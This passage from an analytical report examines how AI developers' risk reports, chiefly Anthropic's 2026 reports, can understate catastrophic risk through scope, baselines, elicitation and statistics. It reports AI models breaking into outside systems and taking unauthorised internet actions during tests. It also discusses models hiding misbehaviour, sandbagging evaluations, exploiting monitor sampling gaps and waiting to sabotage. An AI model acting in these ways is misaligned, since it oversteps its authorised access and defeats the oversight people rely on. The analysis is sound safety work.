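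The misalignment chapter also excludes careless coding and "honest mistakes" by models. Mowshowitz thinks this leaves out much of the danger. He argues that when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, most of the harm was incidental, including damage to OpenAI's own training process. He also cites AI safety researcher Nate Soares's point that a model with good intentions might carelessly launch many assistant models, or train a new model, that turned out to be misaligned. Under Anthropic's definition, the first model would count only as careless.

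The estimate also mostly excludes future models. Anthropic counts the harm that today's models could do by corrupting their successors, but not the danger those successors would pose without that corruption. Mowshowitz would like a forecast, though he largely accepts the choice because the report is already so long. A new report every three to six months partly makes up for the omission.

Finally, the report's cut-off date is July 15, 2026, about a month before Anthropic published it, and several relevant events came later. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed three of the four break-ins by the company's own models. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had taken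 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Claude Opus 5 also came out after the cut-off.

Anthropic let these disclosures affect its grade rather than using the date as a reason to exclude them. But it acknowledged that when it published its grade for Mythos 5, it hadn't yet reviewed the transcripts of the British incident, one of that model's most worrying episodes.

### Are eight pathways enough?

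Anthropic claims that its threat modelling is sufficient, meaning that the risk through unnamed pathways is low. Its argument is roughly that it thought hard about how misalignment could lead to a catastrophe and found these eight pathways, and that for each one, either the harm is unlikely or a safeguard would probably stop it in time. On this reasoning, the eight serve as a sample, so safeguards that handle all of them would probably handle a pathway it missed.

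Mowshowitz accepts that the list of eight pathways is useful and even necessary, but denies that ruling out those dangers rules out the rest. A sample supports that inference only if nobody prepared for it in advance. Machine learning researchers judge a model on questions it hasn't trained on, because a good score on familiar questions proves little. Mowshowitz applies the same standard to Anthropic, which knew the eight pathways while it was building its defences. Its success against them is therefore weaker evidence that the defences would stop a danger it hadn't anticipated.

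The design of Anthropic's internal monitoring partly supports his view. Its automated monitors check for anything that contributes to one of the eight pathways. They also check for broader signs of trouble, such as deceiving users, weakening security, sabotaging a task or trying to escape observation, which could reveal a pathway that nobody had listed. Mowshowitz would add a category for anything the monitor can't explain. That seems an easy improvement, even if it produced many false alarms.

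Anthropic calls misalignment "severe" only if it could contribute to one of the listed priority pathways, so an equally harmful tendency that worked by another route would not qualify. Mowshowitz worries that definitions like this encourage people to treat the chosen examples as the only threats that matter.

Outside reviews can have the same limits. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed only that section and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers working this way can object that a pathway is missing, but they have no other records to search for evidence of it.

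Still, any assessor would have to limit the scope. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) writes that Anthropic's pilot report took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. The resulting 60 pages covered the risk of sabotage by one model. Covering every danger at that depth would probably take so long that the company would retire the model first. Naming pathways also gives critics specific claims to dispute, which a general assurance of safety would not.

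In February, Anthropic gave its reasons for prioritizing sabotage. It said that the potential harm was close to that of the worst risks it could identify, that the danger was plausible once models could work like human researchers, and that studying it would give the company early practice with problems it expected to face later. An assessor with no stake might well prioritize sabotage for the same reasons.

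A narrow estimate misleads when someone uses it as a broad one. Anthropic described its February report as an assessment of the company's activities as a whole. It then concluded from low risks in each of its priority threat models that its continued work on AI passed "a societal cost-benefit test". The benefits it listed were wide-ranging, such as informing the world about AI and making safety practices practical for other companies. If a company counts its benefits broadly but its risks narrowly, the comparison will tend to favour going ahead.

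### Choosing the baseline

The distinction between absolute and marginal risk depends partly on what the model is compared with. Williams and colleagues list several possible baselines, including human performance, the AI models available in an earlier year, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. The choice of baseline can greatly change the estimate of marginal risk.

Suppose the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills a million people would be 0.10% without AI models and 0.12% with only the models of 2023. With all the models now on the market it is 0.38%, and a developer's new model would raise it to 0.40%.

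| Baseline | Risk before the release | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| A world without AI models | 0.10% | 0.30 |
| The models of 2023 | 0.12% | 0.28 |
| Everything now on the market | 0.38% | 0.02 |

The developer could truthfully report any of these increases, although the largest is 15 times the smallest. The smallest is the right one for deciding whether this release makes the world more dangerous. It is a poor guide to whether the world has become too dangerous, because fourteen releases that each added 0.02 points would account for the whole rise since 2023, and every developer could have called its own contribution tiny.

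There are still good reasons to use marginal risk. Williams and colleagues consider it sensible in general and easier to measure, since an assessor can often tell that one model helps an attacker more than another without knowing how likely an attack is. Other industries also use it. For example, a principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art, which makes the best current practice the minimum. A developer that compares itself with a careless competitor instead can use that competitor's poor practice as an excuse. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline being allowed looser safety rules because a rival had killed more people.

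Low estimates of marginal risk also depend on assumptions about how risks combine. Two models with different strengths could be more dangerous together than either alone, for instance if an attacker used one to plan and the other to write code. A developer that assessed its model and a rival's separately, then compared them, would miss this added risk.

Anthropic reports both kinds of risk, which Mowshowitz welcomes, but its definition of absolute risk is unusual. In February, it defined absolute risk as the risk the whole industry would pose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. Risk defined this way has the advantage that it can't shrink just because competitors are dangerous. But if some competitors are more careless than Anthropic, the industry's actual risk will be higher than this figure.

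The choice of what to assess has a similar effect. Anthropic (2025) focused its pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and found that the analysis also applied to Claude Opus 4.1, but not to Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. The company's 2026 risk reports cover its models together. METR's assessment in the spring was broader, covering AI agents inside four companies.

If a company runs ten models, each with an independent 0.2% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe in a given year is about 2%. Across five such companies, it is about 9.5%. A developer that reported on each model separately could truthfully publish 0.2% ten times, and few readers would combine the figures.

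The models a company runs are not fully independent, since it trains them in similar ways. If they shared one flaw and would all fail together or not at all, the company's risk would be only 0.2%, and the choice of unit would make no difference. The actual risk probably lies between that figure and the one for fully independent models. A report on a single model can also miss how models interact. Anthropic uses Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 to monitor the work of its newer models, so a weakness in an older model could let a newer one do more damage.

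### One premise behind many factors

Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, the ability to intentionally undermine the oversight the company relies on. In tests, the models were bad at reasoning without writing it down and at disguising what they did. The claim isn't in the formula, but several of the reassuring words in the table depend on it.

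Anthropic thinks that pervasive hidden misalignment is very unlikely, partly because it has seen none in earlier models or in its tests of the current ones. That is good evidence only if such misalignment would have been visible. The claim that safeguards would stop most of the harm rests on the same assumption, because it depends on monitors noticing misbehaviour. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this assumption were wrong, and lists the possibility of stronger covert capabilities first among the chapter's four limitations. Mowshowitz thinks the assumption is probably true for now but expects it to become less so.

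Estimating factors separately and then multiplying them is risky when they depend on the same premise. In an invented example, an assessor is 90% sure that models can't hide misbehaviour well. If they can't, the chance of unnoticed severe misalignment is 1%, and safeguards would miss 5% of the harm. If they can, the chance is 20%, and safeguards would miss 80%.

Averaged over both possibilities, the chance of misalignment is 2.9% and the fraction missed is 12.5%. Multiplying these gives about 0.36%. But misalignment is most likely in exactly the case where safeguards work worst. The correct calculation multiplies within each case first:

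(0.9 × 0.01 × 0.05) + (0.1 × 0.20 × 0.80) ≈ 1.6%

The assessor who multiplied the averages would report less than a quarter of the true figure. One who assumed the premise was true would report 0.05%, about one thirty-third of the true figure. Nearly all the risk comes from the one-in-ten chance that the premise is false, so even a careful analysis of the case where it is true would barely change the answer.

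Anthropic's formula avoids this mistake as long as its last factor is the fraction of harm that safeguards would miss if hidden misalignment existed (57% in the example), rather than the fraction they would miss on average. Mowshowitz makes this objection to Anthropic's claim that catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. He argues that if misalignment is pervasive and Anthropic hasn't noticed it, something is badly wrong with the company's understanding of its models, which its safeguards depend on. Anthropic made some allowance for this, since it expresses more confidence about mitigating harm from the other kinds of misalignment, but he thinks the allowance is too small.

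Anthropic also argues in the chapter that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe and that current models aren't capable enough. This gives the estimate some support that doesn't rely directly on detecting misbehaviour. But a model that could hide misbehaviour might also hide ability by deliberately doing badly on tests, so the argument isn't wholly independent of the others.

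### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Failing to find a problem is evidence of safety only to the extent that the search would have found it. If a model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous hidden tendency, a clean result from tests that would expose it 90% of the time lowers that chance to about 1%. A clean result from tests that would expose it only 20% of the time lowers it to about 8%. A developer could report in either case that extensive testing found no dangerous tendency, although the second result is much weaker evidence of safety.

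Over the summer, Anthropic had an unplanned test of how much it notices. In the misconfigured tests that led to the break-ins, Claude was told that it was working in a simulation without internet access, although it had access. Anthropic found the first three break-ins only when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review its records. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), its scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts then missed another set in which Claude also had internet access. That set contained a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which had gone unnoticed since January.

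Mowshowitz uses the episode to ask how sure Anthropic can be that it would notice worse behaviour. The comparison is limited, because the company may watch its own systems more closely than an outside partner's tests. But in one respect the episode is more worrying than a failure to catch a skilled deceiver would be, because the break-ins were visible in the transcripts and nobody had looked. Even if models are bad at hiding what they do, the company still has to check carefully enough to notice it.

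Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This much more thorough search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. The absence of a fifth is now stronger evidence than the absence of any incident was in June, at least for this kind of incident.

The case for mitigation also depends on monitoring the right places. Anthropic argues that a model would need several attempts to do serious damage inside the company, that many of them would happen where monitors could see them, that the monitors would catch at least one, and that staff would then prevent the harm. Repeated attempts do make detection much more likely. If each of ten attempts has an independent 10% chance of detection, the chance of catching at least one is 65%.

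But automated monitors check only 0.2% of some traffic, though they check a large share of what models do in Anthropic's most common agent tools. If a model made all ten attempts where the sampling rate was 0.2%, even a perfect monitor would have only a 2% chance of seeing one. Anthropic concedes that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps. When it asked Mythos 5 and Model 2 to guess the system's most important weaknesses, they didn't name the ones Anthropic was worried about. That is reassuring if the models answered honestly, but this again assumes that they don't conceal things well.

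The same dependence affects a more unusual check. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, then asked it whether a draft of the report misrepresented or omitted anything the company knew. A model with that access can catch human omissions that an outsider would miss, but its answer is a weak check on whether Mythos 5 itself is hiding something.

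A clean history may also mislead if models change suddenly. Anthropic lists this among its limitations, and Mowshowitz suggests it could happen if a model could tell that sabotage would probably fail and that getting caught would have serious consequences. Such a model would have reason to wait, and its record would look perfect until it judged an attempt worth the risk. Past good behaviour is poor evidence against this possibility, though nothing shows that current models reason this way.

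### Five small reductions and one missing pathway

A pathway's risk is calculated by multiplying several factors, so small reductions in those factors compound. The following invented numbers describe the yearly chance that a model causes a catastrophe by sabotaging safety research.

| Factor | First estimate | Halved | A reason for halving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has a severe hidden tendency | 20% | 10% | Earlier models showed no sign of one |
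| It acts on the tendency within the year | 50% | 25% | Most of its work offers no opportunity |
| Monitoring misses the sabotage | 40% | 20% | The monitor did well in tests |
| Nobody finds and repairs the damage | 50% | 25% | Researchers repeat important experiments |
| The damage leads to a catastrophe | 10% | 5% | Other protections would also have to fail |
| **All five together** | **0.2%** | **0.00625%** | |

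Halving each factor cuts the product 32-fold, from one in 500 to one in 16,000. Experts could easily disagree, for example, about whether a monitor would miss 20% or 40% of sabotage, so a reviewer who took the rows one at a time might accept every change.

An assessor with no stake in the result would lower some factors and raise others. If each change were equally likely to go up or down, all five would go down only one time in 32. The direction of the changes can therefore be better evidence of bias than the size of any one of them. A reviewer could ask the developer to list the values it considered for each factor, then check how often it chose the most convenient one.

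The reasons in the table also overlap. The clean record of earlier models and the monitor's good test results are both reassuring only if a model would misbehave where people could see it. If that assumption is wrong, both factors are too low. A mistake about monitoring would also affect every pathway that relies on the same monitors, so errors in the other pathways wouldn't cancel it out.

Leaving out a pathway has a different effect, because the total is the sum of the pathways' risks. Suppose the sabotage pathway carries the original 0.2% risk and seven others carry 0.02% each, for a total of about 0.34%. Dropping one of the small pathways lowers the total only to 0.32%, while dropping the sabotage pathway lowers it to 0.14%. Keeping the sabotage pathway but halving all five of its factors has almost the same effect as dropping it, lowering the total to about 0.15%.

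Halving a factor and omitting a pathway can both produce that result, but the omission is harder to challenge because readers can see a halved factor and the reason given for it, whereas an omitted pathway doesn't appear at all. If a ninth pathway carried a 1% risk, the true total would be about 1.34%, nearly four times the published figure, however well the developer had estimated the other eight.

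### Telling convenience from practicality

Almost any simplification of a list of dangers lowers the total risk estimate, because it leaves some of them out. A scope choice that reduces the estimate is therefore weak evidence of bias. It is more useful to ask whether an assessor with no stake in the result and the same amount of time would have made the same choice, and whether the developer allowed for the risk it left out.

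The cut-off date is fairly easy to justify, because nobody can finish a report while its evidence changes every day. Anthropic also counted incidents after that date that made its grade worse, even though it thought its arguments "likely still support" the lower grade, as The Next Web reports. A company simply looking for the lowest defensible grade would have had a good excuse to leave those incidents until the next report. Anthropic also widened what it counts when it moved from a pilot about one model to reports about the whole company.

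Excluding honest mistakes is harder to defend. In February, Anthropic included inadvertent sabotage by a model, and named innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations as one possible cause. By April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, had excluded them, and the August report did the same. The exclusion has a reasonable technical motive, since evidence that a model has no dangerous goals is little evidence that it is careful. But that is a reason to assess mistakes separately, and the August report has no chapter on them.

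Anthropic's misalignment grade rose between the February and August reports, even though the event was defined more narrowly in this respect in August. The rise might have been larger if the definition had stayed the same.

The number of pathways also changed, from nine in the 2025 pilot to eight in both 2026 reports. Outsiders can't infer much from this, because Anthropic may have merged two pathways or dropped one that no longer seemed important. One sentence could explain the change. An explicit allowance for unnamed pathways, with a reason for its size, would be more useful because it would show readers how much of the total the company attributes to dangers it hasn't thought of.

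Outsiders can test the list by comparing it with later incidents that surprise developers. None of the eight pathways obviously describes a model that breaks into an unrelated organisation's systems to finish an assigned task, which Claude models did in four separate incidents. The harm was far from catastrophic, so the incidents don't refute Anthropic's claim that its list is sufficient. But Anthropic attributed them partly to motivated reasoning and to a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and it didn't list this route to harm even though it had described both tendencies in earlier publications.

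## Which experts are asked and how

When test results are no longer clear, a developer has to ask people for their judgement. Obtaining probabilities or judgements through structured questions is called *elicitation*, and the result can depend heavily on who answers and how the questions are worded. The best documented case at an AI company is the staff survey behind Anthropic's February 2026 finding that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher.

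### Sixteen employees and one question

Anthropic graded the risk from automated research "very low" because it thought Opus 4.6 was far from able to do all of its researchers' work. The company's automated tests could no longer show this. On one set of research tasks the model scored 0.613, slightly above the 0.6 that the tests' designer had set as the level of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether better tooling was more than 50% likely to make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none believed the model met this threshold.

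METR examined the survey in March and April 2026 and concluded, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that the results gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. One significant problem was that the lowest possible answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45% had to tick the same box as one who put it at 0.01%. If all 16 had put the chance at 45%, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold. METR suggested adding an option such as "under 1%", or letting staff enter any percentage.

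The wording also favoured a reassuring answer. The title included "ASL 4", Anthropic's name for a stricter level of safeguards, and staff read in the opening line that the survey would help rule that level out or in. Respondents therefore knew that a worrying answer could mean stricter safeguards for the company. The crucial question was in a table labelled as covering abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this might lead staff to understate what the model could do, though it rated the framing a minor issue.

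It gave the same rating to the small sample. If one in six of the company's technical staff had believed the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would still have missed all of them about 5% of the time.

Anthropic sent direct messages only to the five of 16 respondents who had not initially chosen the lowest option. It reported that they had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR noted that employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and included them in its statement that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR objected that this counted a missing answer as a negative one.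 The accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one didn't say.

The follow-up could have distorted the result even if nobody felt pressured, because Anthropic contacted only the respondents who had given the worrying answer. Someone who misread the question and ticked the reassuring box would not have been asked to check it, so the messages could reduce the number of worried respondents but not increase it.

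METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five employees hard, although it had read only summaries of the exchanges. The AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was more critical in a comment reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. He noted that only 11 of the 16 had given a strong signal at first, and saw "clear potential for groupthink and professional/social pressure". But he didn't expect the model to be dangerous.

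METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because it had tested the model itself and found it incapable of the research in question, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. Confidential material from Anthropic also helped, but METR still needed evidence from outside the company to accept "very low".

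Anthropic's February grade may have been too low given the evidence the company had at the time, even though later evidence supported it. METR's view doesn't prove that the grade was too low, because staff who use a model all day learn things about it that are hard to pass on to a reviewer.

The survey also asked about replacing researchers, which is narrower than the risks Anthropic was trying to assess. A model that ran every experiment and analysed every result would not replace researchers if humans still chose the direction of research. METR argues that such a model could still massively speed up AI progress and the risks that come with it.

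### Heavy users and ordinary users

Anthropic's earlier surveys focused on "superusers", the people who got the most out of its models. For Opus 4.6, it included staff from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles to make the sample more representative. Respondents estimated that the model raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%. Anthropic noted that these estimates were more modest than those in the earlier surveys.

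A representative sample is the right one for measuring how much a typical employee gains. But the crucial question was what the model could do after three months of better tooling, and heavy users may know more about that. METR was especially sceptical of such judgements from people who had spent little time with a model. Heavy users may also be enthusiasts who overrate it, so neither group is clearly the right one to ask.

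People seem to be poor judges of how much AI helps them. In METR's (2026) survey of AI use, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR suspected that the highest answers were overstated. Overstated answers make models look more capable, so they would raise an estimate of the risk from automated research. The flaws in Anthropic's survey therefore didn't all bias the risk estimate in the same direction.

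Anthropic repeated the exercise for its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, with 18 staff. One thought the model was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one with three months of further work on tooling. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall after a clarifying conversation, as they had with Opus 4.6, but this time it published the original answers without holding one.

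It correctly called the responses consistent with the model not being a replacement, but they were also consistent with a substantial chance that the model would soon become one. If the one employee was certain and the 13 who gave neither of these answers saw no chance, the average probability was about 17%. If those 13 all put the chance just below 50%, the average was about 53%. Some respondents may again have misread the question, so the group's true estimates could have been lower.

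This time Anthropic relied less on the survey and based its conclusion mainly on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of its risk policy, who had talked to employees and watched how they used the model. The officer could weigh details that a survey misses, but outsiders are even less able to check one executive's impressions than a set of survey answers. Anthropic admitted that the basis for the judgement was hard to make clear to others, and that it was less confident in the conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

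### How far the panel moves the figure

Surveys show that outside experts' estimates of catastrophic risk can vary widely. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the panel put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, got far higher figures from 272 experts. They used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can revise their own. After three rounds, the panel gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. The highest figure was 21.5%, about 70 times the other panel's 0.3%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design.

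Much of that gap probably comes from differences between the questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people. In the Delphi study, the threshold was a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told the experts to use the highest severity level if a risk could cause several types of harm. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would therefore count as a catastrophe.

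The Delphi figures also apply only if companies and governments add no further safeguards against AI risks. When the experts assumed practical new safeguards, only five risks stayed above 10%, though all 24 stayed above 5%. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the severity scale could move individual risks across the 10% line.

A reader cannot combine the 24 figures into a total because the categories overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a bioweapon, for example, could belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If the risks were independent, eighteen of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. The panel's answers imply only that the total is at least 21.5%.

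For a closer comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute put a similar question to four leading AI models. Their median forecast was 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050. The choice between these two panels therefore changes the figure by a factor of about 1.6 for 2030 and three for 2050. Both factors are much smaller than 70, and the difference between them suggests that the panel matters less for the short periods a developer's report covers than for distant ones.

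The experts' profession may also matter less than one would expect. In *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute found no systematic differences between the views of computer scientists, economists, and industry and policy professionals. It also found little difference between experts and *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. However, the typical expert expected significantly less AI progress than the leaders of frontier AI companies did.

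A developer that wanted a low estimate of the danger from AI in general might do better to ask outsiders than its own senior people. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gives a chance above 10% that AI kills everyone within a decade. The outside panel gives a 2% chance by 2050 of an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity, so the two clearly disagree. Dario Amodei's 25% is harder to compare because it is vaguer, although the Forecasting Research Institute describes it as a chance of human extinction within the next few decades.

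None of these figures is an estimate for a single company's current models, so they can't show whether a grade of "very low" is wrong. But a developer could cite a respectable panel for anything from a fraction of a percent to more than 20% if it didn't explain what the panel had been asked.

### Combining the answers

Experts' answers to the same question can differ by a factor of a thousand, and someone has to combine them into one figure. For example, five experts might estimate the yearly risk from a model at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 2% and 10%. The *mean* is the sum of these estimates divided by five, the *median* is the middle estimate, and the *geometric mean* is the fifth root of their product. The table shows all three, and how each changes if the highest or lowest estimate is removed.

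| Method | All five experts | Without the 10% | Without the 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.6% | 0.78% | 3.3% |
| Median | 1% | 0.55% | 1.5% |
| Geometric mean | 0.46% | 0.21% | 1.2% |

For the same five answers, the mean is nearly six times the geometric mean. The most worried expert accounts for about three-quarters of the mean, so leaving that person off the panel cuts the mean by more than two-thirds. The geometric mean is more sensitive to very low answers, and a single answer of zero would make it zero. If the most optimistic expert said 0.0001% instead of 0.01%, the geometric mean would fall from 0.46% to 0.18%, while the mean and the median would barely move.

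Whether the mean or the geometric mean is the better way to combine experts' estimates depends on why the experts disagree. They may all be estimating the same quantity, with errors as likely to multiply it by ten as to divide it by ten. If the true risk is 1% and two experts say 0.1% and 10%, the geometric mean of their estimates is exactly right, while the mean is about 5%. But the experts may instead hold different theories of how AI models behave, only one of which is correct. Someone who considers five such theories equally likely, one of which implies a 10% risk, should use the mean, because it accounts for the one-in-five chance that the risk really is 10%.

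Any real panel probably has both kinds of disagreement, so a developer could defend any of the three methods. If it chose the method after seeing the answers, it could report 0.46% and truthfully call the technique standard. Choosing the method in advance would prevent that. Publishing all five estimates would be better still, since readers could combine them as they liked and see that one expert was very worried.

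Anthropic summarized its staff's productivity estimates with a median for Opus 4.6 and a geometric mean for Mythos Preview. The geometric mean was about four times the productivity without AI. It is a sensible choice for multipliers, but it is never higher than the ordinary mean, so it tends to make a model look less powerful. The choice probably didn't affect Anthropic's conclusion, because the company estimated that productivity gains would have to be roughly ten times larger to double the pace of AI progress.

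The Opus 4.6 survey also combined answers, by counting how many people passed a threshold, but this method discards the most information. With a threshold of 50%, the result for the five invented estimates would be "none".

### Asking people outside the company

A developer could question specialists in the relevant danger, professional forecasters, outside evaluators, former employees or even AI models. Each would have its own weaknesses.

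The most obvious problem with asking outside experts is that most of them can't use unreleased models or read internal test results, so their estimates rest largely on what developers choose to publish. An evaluator with special access can partly overcome this. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a METR team spent 11 weeks in the autumn studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The team reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis.

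Even these outsiders relied partly on what staff told them and couldn't share much of what they learned. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's reading of it. The access did produce an independent opinion. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

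Outsiders may also have a stake in the answer. Someone whose career is built on warning about AI has a reason to join a panel on AI risk and give a high figure, while a consultant who hopes for work from developers has a reason to give a low one. The Delphi panel came from 37 countries and included people from academia, industry, government and civil society, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. This mix makes it less likely that everyone is biased in the same direction. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some panellists may work for organisations with commercial or policy interests in AI. However, individual answers were anonymous, so nobody could win favour with an employer by slanting one.

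Experience can bias experts even when they have no financial interest. In METR's survey of AI use, its own staff reported smaller gains from AI than any other group did. METR suspects that the staff had in mind its past findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them. Their caution may be justified, but evaluators who expect AI to be less useful than people think could underestimate the risk from automated research.

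Knowledge of one field may not carry over to another. A biologist can judge whether a model's instructions for growing a pathogen would work, but probably not whether the developer's filters would block them. METR said it lacked the expertise in weapons and cybersecurity to investigate Anthropic's claim that automated AI research would give early warning of automation in other dangerous fields. Superforecasters have a proven record, but mostly on events that happen often enough to be scored, and catastrophes are too rare for that.

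AI models can answer thousands of questions, and in July 2026 one matched superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark. But all four models in the institute's ensemble came from OpenAI or Anthropic. A developer that trained its models to sound measured about AI could unintentionally lower the models' forecasts. There is no sign that this has happened, although the forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Anthropic's Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra).

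Employees know the models best, so they remain hard to replace as respondents. A developer could get more honest answers from them by having an outside body run an anonymous survey in several rounds, as in a Delphi study. With this method, all 16 respondents in the Opus 4.6 survey would have received the same clarification of the threshold and read the reasons given by the five who disagreed. Some of the five might still have lowered their estimates, but some of the other 11 might have raised theirs.

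## How uncertainty is reported and thresholds are applied

Test results and expert judgements usually give a developer a range of plausible risk estimates. To publish a headline result, the developer has to choose one point in that range or decide whether the range counts as above or below a threshold. Either choice can lower the reported risk without changing what the developer believes.

### One belief, three figures

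Suppose an assessor thinks a model's yearly risk of causing a catastrophe is as likely to be above 1 in 10,000 as below it. The assessor's uncertainty is *lognormal*, meaning that the logarithm of the risk follows a normal distribution, and each standard deviation multiplies or divides the risk by ten. The assessor is therefore about 68% sure that the true risk is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000.

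The *median* of this distribution is 1 in 10,000. The *95th percentile*, the level that the assessor is 95% sure the risk doesn't exceed, lies 1.645 standard deviations higher. Since 10 to the power of 1.645 is about 44, it comes to 44 in 10,000. The *mean* averages all the possible risks, weighted by how probable each one is. For a lognormal distribution,

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

where *σ* is the natural logarithm of the factor per standard deviation. With a factor of ten, *σ* is about 2.3 and the mean is about 14 in 10,000.

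The developer could truthfully publish any of the three figures. The gap between them grows with the assessor's uncertainty, as the table shows for risks per 10,000.

| Factor per standard deviation | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.8 | 6 |
| 5 | 1 | 3.7 | 14 |
| 10 | 1 | 14 | 44 |

The median is the same in every row. A developer that publishes medians can therefore discover that it knows much less than it thought without having to change its published figure.

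A regulator deciding whether to permit such models should care most about the mean. If it permitted 10,000 of them for a year, each with a risk drawn independently from the distribution in the bottom row, it should expect about 14 catastrophes, not one. The median is a fair answer to "What is your best guess?", but a poor guide to how much harm to expect.

A developer could reasonably object to publishing the mean, 14 in 10,000, as the headline figure because it depends mostly on a guess about extreme cases. About three-quarters of it comes from the worst 5% of the possibilities, which the assessor knows least about, and the assessor gives only a one-in-eight chance that the risk is really that high. These are reasons to publish the range along with the mean. A median published alone would not reflect those extreme cases at all.

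### What a clean test record allows

A test with no failures also leaves uncertainty. If a model fails at random in 1% of trials, its chance of passing 300 trials in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, 300 clean trials are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 1%. Under what statisticians call the *rule of three*, the upper limit on the failure rate after *n* trials with no failures is about 3/*n*. METR applied the same arithmetic to people instead of trials when it complained that Anthropic had surveyed only 16 employees.

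The developer could report that it saw no failures in those 300 trials, or that the failure rate might be as high as 1%. It could also estimate the rate at about 0.3% using Laplace's formula, which gives an expected rate of 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* trials without a failure. The formula assumes that every failure rate seemed equally plausible before the test. "No failures" sounds the safest, but it is the only description that doesn't account for the chance that the developer was lucky.

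Lowering the upper limit on the failure rate to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 trials without a failure. Even that limit may not be reassuring for a popular model, which could still fail 100 times a day if it received a million risky requests daily. A single failure is usually not enough to cause a catastrophe, because an attacker who gets a dangerous answer still has to use it.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of one question may provide little more evidence than a single trial. If a model can detect that it is being tested and behaves better as a result, no number of clean trials can usefully limit the estimate of how often it misbehaves elsewhere.

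### What a grade hides

Suppose a scale labels yearly risks below 1 in 1,000 "very low" and those from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 "low". Grading the risk in the example by its median gives "very low", while using the mean or the 95th percentile gives "low". If the developer publishes neither the ranges nor the method, readers can't tell that the choice of statistic determined the grade.

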